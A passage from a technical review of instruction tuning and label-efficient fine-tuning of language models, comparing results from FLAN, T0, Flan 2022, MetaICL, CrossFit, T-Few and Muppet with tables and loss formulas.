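| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
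| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Training on raw inputs gave no gain over the untuned model on average. Training with dataset names gave about half of FLAN's gain, and using instructions instead gave the rest. The test was slightly unfair to the raw-input model, which had not been trained on instructions. There was no good alternative, because without a prompt nothing would have indicated which task to perform.

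Dataset names score higher than instructions on inference only because of CommitmentBank, which has just 56 test examples. On the other four inference datasets, the two versions score about the same. The advantage of instructions comes from the other three clusters and is largest for closed-book questions and reading comprehension.

Much smaller models gave a different answer. Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU*, worked with versions of BART that have 139 million and 406 million parameters. They used 46 dialogue tasks, such as classifying what a speaker intends or writing the next reply. In each of three rounds they trained on 40 tasks and tested on the other six without examples, which gave 18 test tasks. They measured each ingredient separately:

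- **General multi-task training.** A 406-million-parameter BART that had already trained on T0's kind of data beat the plain version by 14.5 points on classification (a relative gain of 57%) but by only 0.6 points on text generation. Apart from summarisation, nearly all of that data was classification.
- **Multi-task training on dialogue.** This had the largest effect. Without any instructions, it raised the plain 406-million-parameter model by 20.4 points on classification and 3 on generation. Across all the models the relative gain averaged 37.6%.
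- **Instructions.** Adding them to the dialogue training improved scores by about 2% on average, and the effect was inconsistent. The larger plain model gained 4% on classification and lost 2% on generation, while the smaller one lost 1% and gained 3%.

Albalak and colleagues kept an answer template in every prompt, so even their version without instructions gave some clue to the task, whereas FLAN's input-only version gave none. Their dialogue tasks were also more alike than FLAN's task clusters, which left less for an instruction to explain. The 2% figure may therefore reflect the set-up as much as the models' small size.

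The same team then fine-tuned the models on 10, 50 or 100 labelled examples of each new task. They expected instructions to matter less as the number of examples grew, because the examples also show what the task is. The results roughly matched this expectation. With 10 or 50 examples, the smallest model did better with instructions, but with 100 it did best without them. The BART model with general multi-task training gained nothing from instructions once it had more than 10 examples.

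### Several wordings of one instruction

With one dataset per cluster, increasing the number of instruction templates per dataset from one to four or ten had a negligible effect on FLAN, and with four datasets per cluster it had none. FLAN's developers had expected ten templates per dataset to stop the model from depending on one wording.

Training T0 on one prompt per dataset brought a large gain over the untuned model, and adding more prompts helped further. An average of 5.7 prompts per dataset improved the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the gap between good and bad test prompts on 7. Webson and colleagues suggest that each extra prompt helped T0 more than FLAN because T0's prompts varied more in length and style. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. T0 is also less than a tenth of FLAN's size, and a smaller model might depend more on variety in its prompts.

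Training T0 on more datasets did not reliably make it less sensitive to prompt wording. With 49 training datasets, the spread in scores across test prompts narrowed on only one of the five inference datasets, and with 55 it narrowed on two.

The wording of the instruction at test time can matter much more than any of this. On a dialogue task that involved choosing the right answer to a question, the smallest BART scored between 27% and 63% depending on the instruction. The three worst instructions all involved replacing a special mask symbol, which the model had rarely encountered in that kind of sentence. They averaged 39%, while the other seven averaged 60%. A user without labelled data could not detect this problem.

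### Model size

Wei and colleagues applied FLAN's instruction tuning to models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. It improved scores on held-out tasks for the two largest models and lowered them for the other three. They suggested that learning around 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

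Other groups soon got gains from much smaller models. T0 improved on its base model at both 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, T5-Base, with about 250 million parameters, kept improving on held-out questions as the number of training tasks grew to 1,836. It has about a thirtieth of the parameters of the largest FLAN model that got worse, and it trained on more than forty times as many tasks. This result is hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation, at least as a general rule. Capacity may still explain why small models lost more on their held-in tasks as the mixture grew.

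The experiments differ in several other ways that could account for the conflict.

| Difference | FLAN's smaller models | T0 and Flan-T5 | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and pretraining | Decoder only, trained to predict the next token | Encoder and decoder, trained first to fill gaps in text | No direct test |
| Number of tasks | About 40 | 39 datasets for T0, up to 1,836 tasks for Flan-T5 | Tested on T5 only |
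| Prompts | Short templates | More varied for T0; with and without worked examples for Flan-T5 | Tested, but not on small decoder-only models |
| Batch size | 8,192 tokens | About a million tokens for T0 | Tested in ExT5, for a different purpose |
| Base model's ability to follow prompts | Not isolated | Near chance for T0's base model | No direct test |

Webson and colleagues name two likely causes of the results in the first two rows. One is the use of an encoder, together with the gap-filling pretraining. An encoder reads the whole prompt at once, so its representation of each word can draw on the words before and after it, while a decoder-only model reads strictly from left to right. The other is the variety of their prompts. They left investigating both to later work. The number of tasks can't fully explain the results, because T0 used about as many datasets as FLAN's model-size experiment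 did.

Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on Flan 2021 data, and it scored 41.4% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. So that data doesn't harm every model below 8 billion parameters, and the harm to FLAN's smaller models more likely came from the base model or the training procedure. Batch size is one possible cause. FLAN's batches held about eight full-length sequences, while T0's held 1,024, and Aribandi and colleagues had found that small batches weakened the benefit of adding tasks.

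The result in the last row is due to measurement, because T0's base model scored near chance and its score could not fall much, while FLAN's smaller base models may have started higher.

Among models that do improve, size still affects how much they gain. The two plain BART models scored about the same before multi-task training, but the 139-million-parameter model then gained 6.5 points on average and the 406-million-parameter one gained 13.3. Developers now routinely release tuned decoder-only models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, so FLAN's result is no reason to avoid tuning one. However, these newer models don't show why instruction tuning hurt FLAN's smaller models in 2021, because their pretraining may already have included instruction data.

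### How Flan 2022 arranged its data

Longpre and colleagues also removed features of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5's training data, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions each version answered correctly, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

| Version | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |
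| Without balanced sources | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without prompts containing solved examples | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Without worked reasoning | 47.5 | 46.9 |

Reversed tasks, which Longpre and colleagues call input inversion, made the biggest difference to zero-shot scores. Reversing a task, for instance by having the model write a question to fit an answer, needs no new labels, so it is useful when labelled data are scarce. Input inversion did not improve zero-shot scores on held-in tasks, so its benefit lies in preparing the model for unfamiliar ones. Results from T0 support this on a smaller scale, as adding prompts that changed the original task raised its median score on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

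Training on prompts with solved examples improved scores whether or not the test prompt contained examples. Without these training prompts, the score on test prompts with examples fell by almost 14 points. More surprisingly, making them just 5% of the training prompts noticeably improved zero-shot scores, where the test prompt has no examples. Results were best when they made up anywhere between 10% and 90%, so the developer doesn't need to find an exact ratio. However, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, zero-shot scores were slightly higher without them (27.6 against 26.2).

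Balancing means setting each source's share of the training. Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of removing each source, then chose the weights partly by intuition. In a separate comparison, their weights beat equal weights by only 0.8 points on MMLU. Most of the five-point gain in the table may therefore come from avoiding a very lopsided mixture, which doesn't require precise weights.

### Dividing a labelling budget among tasks

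All these experiments used existing labels. A developer who has to pay for new labels must decide which tasks to buy them for. In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) assume that the developer has plenty of unlabelled prompts, already sorted by task, but can afford to label only some of them.

Their method gives more labels to tasks on which the base model is less confident. The model first answers every prompt. Its confidence in an answer is the product of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens, and $\text{conf}_t$ is the average over all the prompts in task $t$. The number of labels for that task is then

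$$\alpha_t = \frac{C}{\text{conf}_t}$$

with a minimum of five and a maximum set by the number of prompts available. The constant $C$ makes the total match the budget. If average confidence is 0.5 on one task and 0.1 on another, the second gets five times as many labels.

The team tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 90,000 examples from Flan 2022 that cover 1,691 tasks. They hid the answers and revealed only those that each method selected. They also tried an equal split between tasks, and ActiveIT, an older method that labels everything in the least confident tasks and nothing elsewhere. These are the MMLU scores:

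| Method | 20,000 labels | 30,000 labels | 45,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.7 | 46.3 | 47.9 |
| Equal split between tasks | 45.8 | 46.3 | 48.6 |
| ActiveIT | 47.5 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| Weighted by low confidence | 47.9 | 48.3 | 48.5 |

With all 90,000 labels, the model scored 48.9. The weighted method matched random selection of 45,000 labels using only 20,000. Despite the paper's title, task diversity alone did little. Splitting the labels equally across tasks was no better than random selection at the two smaller budgets, and ActiveIT, which ignores diversity, came close to the weighted method at 20,000. Most of the early gain seems to come from favouring tasks where the model was unsure. On BIG-Bench Hard, no method was consistently best.

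Arabelly and colleagues also claim to reduce the number of labels needed by up to 80%, based on Dolly, a set of human-written examples in eight categories. Training on 3,000 labels chosen by the weighted method gave 39.7% on MMLU, while training on all 13,500 gave 35.3%. Dolly is an odd basis for measuring this reduction, because using the full set produced a worse model. The MMLU results also omit the untuned model, so training on Dolly may have lowered the score, and the weighted method may only have made the drop smaller.

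Another weakness is that the confidence measure multiplies token probabilities, so it falls as answers get longer. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.9 in a one-token answer and about 0.005 in a fifty-token one. The method may therefore allocate labels to tasks with long answers regardless of how well the model performs on them. A developer could correct for length by averaging over tokens, though this would differ from the method the team tested.

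## Learning a new task from tens of labelled examples

A user with a few dozen labelled examples can put them in the prompt or use them to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning every parameter means storing a full copy of the model for each task, so researchers often use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of added or selected parameters and freezes the rest.

Instruction tuning may no longer help when tens of labelled examples are available. On sentiment, trivia and translation, FLAN's base model matched FLAN with only five or ten examples in the prompt.

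### Examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on prompts containing up to 16 solved examples, then tested it on held-out tasks whose prompts also contained examples. FLAN did better with examples than without them on every task cluster. The examples helped most with translation, closed-book questions and turning data records into sentences, perhaps because they show what form the answer should take. Scores also varied less between templates, so the wording of the instruction matters less to a user who has some labelled examples.

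Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, dropped the instructions and trained a model specifically to learn from examples. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model with 770 million parameters. At each step, the training program picked a task and drew 17 examples from it. The model received 16 of them with their answers, followed by the last input, and training raised the probability of the last answer:

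$$P(y_{17} \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{16}, y_{16}, x_{17})$$

For a new task, the user supplies 16 labelled examples in the same format, and the parameters stay fixed.

One of the team's tests matches label scarcity well. They trained on 61 tasks with at least 10,000 examples each and tested on 26 tasks with fewer, using 16 labelled examples from each and repeating the test with five different sets of 16. The table gives the average score and the score with the worst set. The worst score matters because a real user has only one set. In the "channel" versions, the model estimates the probability of the input given each label, instead of the probability of each label given the input.

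| Method | Labels from the new task | Average | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0 | 34.8 | |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 0 | 35.6 | |
| GPT-2 Large, examples in prompt | 16 | 38.2 | 35.3 |
| MetaICL | 16 | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, examples in prompt, channel | 16 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| MetaICL, channel | 16 | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on the new task | 16 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
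| Multi-task fine-tuning, then the new task | 16 | 52.0 | 47.9 |

Training on other tasks added five or six points whether the 16 labels went into the prompt or were used for fine-tuning. Without labels it added less than a point, but that comparison is harsh because a model given neither instructions nor examples has little to indicate what the task is. With fine-tuning, the gain on the worst set of labels was almost eight points, so training on other tasks also gave some protection against an unlucky draw.

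MetaICL's performance depended heavily on the choice of training tasks. It averaged 45.6 when trained on 13 varied tasks, more than when trained on all 61. When trained on 13 tasks limited to sentiment, topics and hate speech, it averaged 38.8, barely more than the untrained model.

On 12 target tasks that had written instructions, adding them raised MetaICL from 40.4 to 43.2 and its channel version from 42.2 to 46.9. But they also raised GPT-2 Large without MetaICL's training from 34.5 to 45.2, with the same 16 examples in the prompt. That put it ahead of the ordinary version of MetaICL and less than two points behind the channel version. For the ordinary version, instructions and MetaICL's training therefore look more like substitutes, although Min and colleagues describe them as largely complementary.

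### Fine-tuning after multi-task training

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN as a starting point for prompt tuning. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Prompt tuning puts a few extra vectors, ten in this case, in front of the input and trains only those. For each task in SuperGLUE, the team compared LaMDA-PT with a version of FLAN trained without any data from that task's cluster.

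FLAN did better than its base model, LaMDA-PT, both with the full training sets and with only 32 examples. Its lead was often more than 10%, especially with 32 examples. This comparison is cleaner than most because the two models had the same size, labels and tuning method. The team had also adjusted the method to improve LaMDA-PT's results, so any bias in the settings probably favoured LaMDA-PT.

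Before FLAN, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) ran a broader test in *CROSSFIT* on a much smaller model, the 139-million-parameter BART. They gathered 160 tasks, by their own count, and limited each classification task to 16 training examples per class and every other task to 32 in total. They fine-tuned BART on some of the tasks together, then fine-tuned the resulting model separately on each held-out task. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the original BART directly on each held-out task.

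Because the tasks used different metrics, the team averaged relative changes. If $s_t$ is the score on task $t$ with direct fine-tuning and $s'_t$ is the score after multi-task training, the average relative gain over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{ARG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{s'_t - s_t}{s_t}$$

If a score rose from 50 to 70 on one task and fell from 40 to 30 on another, the relative changes would be 40% and −25%, which average 7.5%. Low starting scores can produce very large percentages, so these gains are not comparable with gains in points.

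| Held-out tasks | Training tasks | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random | 120 others | 35.1% |
| 9 reading comprehension | 42 other question answering | 32.8% |
| 4 paraphrase | 61 other classification | 18.2% |
| 8 inference | 57 other classification | 16.9% |
| 22 multiple-choice questions | 29 other question answering | 12.2% |
| 10 classification | 45 classification | 11.7% |
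| The same 10 | 45 with no classification | 11.9% |

Ye and colleagues also tried three meta-learning algorithms, designed to produce models that adapt quickly. Plain multi-task training did best in four of their eight splits of the tasks. Across all methods and splits, about 51% of results on held-out tasks improved by more than 5%, 36% changed little and 13% got worse by more than 5%. The tasks that got worse included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and splitting web addresses into words. Both resemble BART's pretraining task, repairing damaged text, and the team suspects that multi-task training made the model forget some of that pretraining. FLAN's losses on sentence-completion tasks may have a similar cause.

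Using eight times as many examples per training task increased the average gain by only 4%. A developer with a small budget for auxiliary data may therefore not need many examples from each task.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the type of training task hardly matters, but MetaICL's fine-tuning results suggest that it does. Direct fine-tuning averaged 50.7 across 20 classification tasks. Training first on other classification tasks raised this average to 53.5, while training first on other types of task raised it only to 51.2. The two studies used only ten and 20 target tasks respectively, so neither result is conclusive.

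CrossFit also used twice as many labels as its headline numbers, because each task came with a second labelled set of the same size for choosing settings such as the learning rate. A task with two classes therefore needed 64 labels, not 32.

### The T-Few recipe

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, tried to remove the need for that second set by fixing every setting in advance. Their recipe, T-Few, starts from T0 because it gave the best results of the models tried in preliminary experiments. They developed the recipe on T0 with 3 billion parameters, then applied it to T0 with 11 billion. T-Few has three other components.

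**Extra loss terms.** The team's tests had fixed answer choices, and the model's answer was the choice it considered most probable. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the correct answer. T-Few keeps that loss, averaged over the answer's tokens, and adds two more terms. The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of the wrong answers as well. If an input $x$ has $N$ wrong answers and the $n$th, $\hat{y}^{(n)}$, has $T^{(n)}$ tokens, it is

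$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T^{(n)}} \log\left(1 - p(\hat{y}^{(n)}_t \mid x, \hat{y}^{(n)}_{<t})\right)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} T^{(n)}}$$

The subscript $<t$ means the tokens before the $t$th.

The third term deals with length. Suppose a model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.6 and each token of a four-token answer 0.7. Multiplying gives 0.36 for the short answer and 0.24 for the long one, so the short answer wins although its tokens are less probable. T-Few instead scores an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens by its average log-probability per token:

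$$\beta(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the correct answer, $-\beta(x,y)$ is the ordinary loss. The length-normalised loss trains the model to give that answer the best score among the choices:

$$L_{\text{LN}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\beta(x,y))}{\exp(\beta(x,y)) + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(\beta(x,\hat{y}^{(n)}))}$$

If the correct answer has a $\beta$ of −0.5 and the only wrong answer has −0.7, this loss is about 0.60. It falls as the gap widens. T-Few adds the three losses, which avoids choosing weights for them.

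When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all of the smaller T0's parameters, average accuracy on the 11 datasets held out from T0's training was 60.7% with the ordinary loss and 63.3% when they added an unlikelihood loss and a length-normalised loss. In the main text, they attribute an intermediate score of 62.7% to length normalisation, but their appendix shows that this score came from adding only the unlikelihood loss, and that adding only length normalisation gave 63.25%. The unlikelihood loss therefore added almost nothing once length normalisation was in place.

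**The (IA)³ vectors.** T-Few freezes T0 and trains small vectors that rescale its activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Each layer of T0 contains attention, which combines information from different tokens. Attention compares a query from one token with keys from the others to decide how much weight each should have, then takes a weighted sum of their values. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and each key has $d_k$ entries, (IA)³ changes attention to

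$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q(l_k \odot K^T)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(l_v \odot V)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $l_k$ and $l_v$ are the trained vectors. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately using weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and a nonlinear function $\gamma$. A third vector rescales its intermediate result:

$$(l_{\text{ff}} \odot \gamma(W_1 x))W_2$$

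Every entry in the vectors starts at 1, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. During training, an entry can fall towards 0 and suppress a feature, or rise above 1 and amplify it. The smaller T0 needs about 540,000 entries, around 0.02% of its parameters. One batch can also include examples from different tasks, with a different set of vectors for each task.

(IA)³ scored 64.6% and was the only parameter-efficient method Liu and colleagues tried that beat full fine-tuning, which scored 63.3%. Prompt tuning scored only about 48 to 51%. This is hard to reconcile with FLAN's results, though the FLAN model was more than 40 times as large, and Liu and colleagues saw signs that their prompt tuning was unstable.

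Before using any labels from the target task, the team pretrained the (IA)³ vectors for 100,000 steps on the mixture of tasks used to train T0. This raised the average from 64.6% to 65.8%.

For each new task, T-Few then trains the vectors for 1,000 steps on batches of eight examples. With 50 labelled examples, training uses each one about 160 times. For the larger T0, training took half an hour on one Nvidia A100 GPU, cost about $2 in 2022, and produced a 4.2-megabyte file.

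### T-Few against GPT-3 and on real-world tasks

Liu and colleagues used the same number of labelled examples per dataset as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, between 20 and 70. T-Few averaged 72.4% on the 11 datasets, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and the examples in its prompt, averaged 66.6%. T-Few's largest leads were on natural language inference, where it scored 59.3% on the first round of ANLI, compared with 36.8% for GPT-3. GPT-3 scored higher on HellaSwag and Winogrande, two datasets on which T0 had already done poorly without labels.

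T-Few also needed far less computation to make predictions. GPT-3 had to process all the examples again for each one, which took over 1,000 times as much computation.

These results don't show that fine-tuning is better than prompting in general. GPT-3 was a base model, while T-Few had both multi-task training and fine-tuning. The team couldn't test prompting on T0 because adding examples to its prompts made it worse, probably because its training prompts contained none. Flan 2022 later avoided this problem by including prompts with examples in its training data. The team also developed T-Few using the same 11 datasets, so some of its design choices may suit those datasets unusually well.

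RAFT is a more independent test, with 11 classification tasks built to resemble practical work, such as spotting complaints on Twitter, finding potentially unfair terms of service and deciding which papers belong in a systematic review. Each has 50 labelled examples and no validation set, and the test labels are hidden. T-Few averaged 75.8%, the human baseline 73.5%, the next-best method 69.6% and GPT-3 62.7%.

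T-Few was the first method to beat the human average, and it outscored humans on seven of the 11 tasks. On detecting hate speech, it scored 58.6%, well below the humans' 72.2%. Another task had 77 types of bank enquiry, too many for 50 examples to cover, so the team listed all the class names in the prompt. T-Few scored 69.5% on that task, compared with 60.7% for humans.

### How much of T-Few's score comes from T0

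Liu and colleagues report that T0 averages 66.9% without labels, which would put it slightly ahead of GPT-3 with examples. But the scores they list for T0 on the 11 datasets average 62.5%. Averaging the listed scores for T-Few and GPT-3 does reproduce their reported averages, so 62.5% is the better figure to compare with those.

| 11-billion-parameter model | Labels per dataset | Average accuracy |
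|---|---|---|
| T5+LM, examples in prompt | 20–70 | 49.6 |
| T0 | 0 | 62.5 |
| T0 with (IA)³ and the ordinary loss | 20–70 | 69.7 |
| T0 with (IA)³ and the extra losses | 20–70 | 70.8 |
| T-Few, with pretrained vectors as well | 20–70 | 72.4 |

T-Few gained 9.9 points over T0 used without labelled examples. About 7.2 came from plain (IA)³ fine-tuning and 2.7 from the extra losses and vector pretraining. The effects of those two additions depended on each other. Pretraining the vectors without the extra losses gave 68.3% accuracy, worse than doing neither. Without pretrained vectors, nearly all of the extra losses' 1.1-point gain came from one dataset, HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 64.5%.

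The table can't show what T0's multi-task training was worth, because T5+LM received its labels in the prompt. Ivison, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors*, supplied the missing comparison at 3 billion parameters. They applied (IA)³ to both T5+LM and T0, with the same 20 to 70 labels per dataset. These are the averages on the same 11 datasets:

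| 3-billion-parameter model | No labels | 20–70 labels |
|---|---|---|
| T5+LM | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| T0 | 52.0 | 60.1 |

Multi-task training added 9.0 points without labels and 8.7 with them. If it had only taught the model to understand what the user wanted, a few dozen labels should have reduced this gain more. T5+LM with labels did about as well as T0 without any, so on these datasets multi-task training helped roughly as much as the labels did.

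The steady average hides differences between datasets. On StoryCloze, T0's lead shrank from 33.5 points to 10 because T5+LM learned quickly from the labels. On COPA, the cause-and-effect dataset, the lead grew from 14 points to about 20 because T5+LM barely improved. On Winogrande, neither model did better than guessing.

T-Few's developers chose (IA)³ and its settings for T0, and rescaling alone may be too small a change to adapt an untuned model. Full fine-tuning might therefore have helped T5+LM more. Even so, the result is strong evidence that multi-task training accounts for a large part of T-Few's performance.

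A different training mixture worked better than T0's. Ivison and colleagues used unlabelled examples of each target task to find similar labelled examples in P3, the collection used to train T0. They fine-tuned T5+LM on these, at most 2% of the collection, before applying (IA)³ with the target labels. This raised the average to 64.1%. The method still worked when the search used only the 20 to 70 labelled examples. But random subsets of the same size, with equal shares for each task, reached 63.6%, so most of the improvement over T0 did not require searching for similar examples. Uneven sampling may have lowered T0's score.

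### Few-label tests on newer models

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, looked for the amount of tuning that works best with examples in the prompt. Developers rarely publish the intermediate versions of a model from the tuning process, so the team approximated them by mixing the parameters of the base and tuned versions:

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

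Partial adaptation needs no training. It gives the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the fully tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. The experiments covered nine values of $\lambda$, 18 models and 21 datasets, with one to 20 examples in the prompt.

None of the 18 models did best at full strength. For 17 of them, a mixture of the base and tuned versions beat both, usually with $\lambda$ near the middle of its range. Most gains were small. The largest was on Llama 3 8B, which scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 when fully tuned and 61.9 halfway between. Because the team picked the best $\lambda$ on the same benchmark they reported, some of each gain is probably luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why full strength was never best in 18 cases.

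The base version beat the tuned version in 9 of the 18 pairs. In the Llama family, the base version did better in every Llama 2 and Llama 3 pair, and the tuned version did better in every pair from Llama 3.1 onward. Later tuning methods may do less harm to a model's ability to learn from examples.

Partial adaptation made the models worse at answering open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to such requests with those of GPT-4, the best mixture for Llama 3 8B had a win rate almost 16 percentage points lower than the fully tuned model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was under one point. As in other comparisons of released models, the tuned versions had usually also been trained with reinforcement learning. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning encourage long, conversational answers, which hurt performance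 on tasks that need a short, exact answer.

Munjal and colleagues found that base models had a stronger advantage on MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations. With one worked example in the prompt, every base model except the smallest Qwen3 beat its tuned version. Examples lowered the score in five of the ten comparisons in their table, although they conclude that examples help base models. Llama 3B, for instance, fell from 62.1% to 46.4% on MedCalc. The models were again allowed 20 attempts at each problem.

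*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) objects more generally that directly comparing a tuned model with a base model given a few examples is unfair, because the tuned model has seen far more labelled data. This is a problem for anyone studying what pretraining alone can do. It matters less to a user with few labels, because the developer has already paid for the other tasks' labels.

None of these three studies fine-tuned the base and tuned versions on the same few dozen labels, as the T5+LM and T0 experiment did. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did fine-tune newer models, but to compare ways of using the labels. They gave Gemma 2 models 30 labelled examples of each task in BIG-Bench Hard and tried prompting, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained solved examples. The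 last method uses MetaICL's format but trains only on the target task.

| Method, with 30 labels | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| Examples in prompt | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning with examples in prompt | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |

Combining the two methods was clearly best, and it let the 9-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter model that used prompting alone. The order of prompting alone and ordinary fine-tuning is less certain, because ordinary fine-tuning rose to 59.1% and overtook prompting when the team fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model with LoRA, a popular parameter-efficient method.

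Researchers disagree about how many labels fine-tuning needs before it overtakes prompting. Bornschein and colleagues found that 10 to 100 were often enough. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. The studies used different tasks and models, so a user with 50 labels would do better to try both methods than to rely on either number.

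Comparing training settings normally means holding back some labelled examples for testing. Bornschein and colleagues avoided this by giving the model the examples one at a time. The model predicts the answer to each new example, which counts towards its score, and then trains on it. Every label is therefore used for both testing and training, and the running score shows which settings work best.

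## Learning curves with hundreds or thousands of labels

A learning curve plots a model's score on a task against the number of labelled examples in its training set. Comparing the curves of a base model and its instruction-tuned version gives two measures of what instruction tuning is worth to someone who plans to fine-tune. With the same number of labels $n$, the benefit is a difference in score:

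$$s_{\text{tuned}}(n) - s_{\text{base}}(n)$$

At the same score $s$, it is the share of labels saved, where $n(s)$ is the number of labels a model needs to reach that score:

$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{tuned}}(s)}{n_{\text{base}}(s)}$$

The share of labels saved is the more attractive figure because labels cost money, but it can mislead where the learning curve is nearly flat. In *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 separately on each of 119 tasks. The average score was 68.91 with up to 1,000 labels per task and 70.99 with all the available labels, almost four times as many. On a curve that flat, any two-point improvement, such as one from a better prompt, looks like a saving of three-quarters of the labels. Comparing models with the same labels and prompts guards against this mistake.

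Learning curves can also cross. *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen2-VL, an instruction-tuned model that accepts images, with ResNet, an ordinary image classifier, on sorting radio galaxies into two classes. With very few labels, Qwen2-VL overfitted and did worse than ResNet. It caught up at about 145 labels and kept improving.

### Muppet

Some months before FLAN, *Muppet* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether multi-task training makes a model a better starting point for fine-tuning. The researchers used BART and RoBERTa, a model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained each model on 46 datasets with 4.8 million labelled examples in total. They used no written instructions. Most classification datasets had their own output layer, which identified the task.

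Losses from such different tasks are hard to combine. A model that guesses evenly between two classes has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, while one that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. Aghajanyan and colleagues divided each loss by the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so that a model that guesses evenly has a loss of 1 on every task. They also combined several datasets in each update.

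The table gives scores after ordinary fine-tuning, first without the extra stage and then with it.

| Dataset | In Muppet's mixture | RoBERTa-Base | RoBERTa-Large | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | Yes | 78.7 → 87.8 | 88.1 → 92.8 | 87.0 → 92.4 |
| MNLI (inference) | Yes | 87.6 → 88.1 | 90.2 → 90.8 | 89.9 → 89.9 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 65.1 → 69.0 | 83.4 → 86.4 | 84.1 → 75.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 66.2 → 69.4 | 78.1 → 79.2 | 78.1 → 74.8 |
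| OpenBookQA (science questions) | Yes | 63.8 → 64.6 | 73.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 70.8 |
| Hyperpartisan (one-sided news) | No | 84.2 → 85.8 | 90.4 → 92.5 | 85.1 → 87.2 |
| Sentence parsing | No | 95.1 → 94.5 | 94.5 → 95.7 | 91.1 → 94.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | No | 93.7 → 93.2 | 93.4 → 97.9 | 91.8 → 97.2 |

RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MNLI has hundreds of thousands, so the contrast between their results fits the idea that multi-task training helps most when labels are few. But both datasets were in the mixture, so Muppet had already trained on RTE's labels and on several much larger inference datasets before the team fine-tuned it on RTE. The nine-point gain on RTE therefore shows the value of many labelled examples of the same kind of task, which someone with a really new task doesn't have.

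The unseen datasets are a better guide, and most of their gains were smaller. Scores rose by about two points on Hyperpartisan and three on Adversarial NLI (53.7 to 56.9 with all the training data), although the mixture contained other inference datasets. The gains of four or five points in tagging look less reliable. Without the extra stage, RoBERTa-Large scored slightly below RoBERTa-Base on both parsing and tagging, which suggests that the team hadn't tuned the larger model's baseline well.

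After Muppet's training, BART scored lower on all three commonsense datasets, by more than eight points on HellaSwag, even though the training had included them. FLAN and T0 also did poorly on HellaSwag, but RoBERTa improved on it, so the task alone can't explain the drop. Aghajanyan and colleagues report that Muppet's training didn't work at all on BART until they added a stabilising loss, so BART's training may have been less successful.

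### How many datasets Muppet needed

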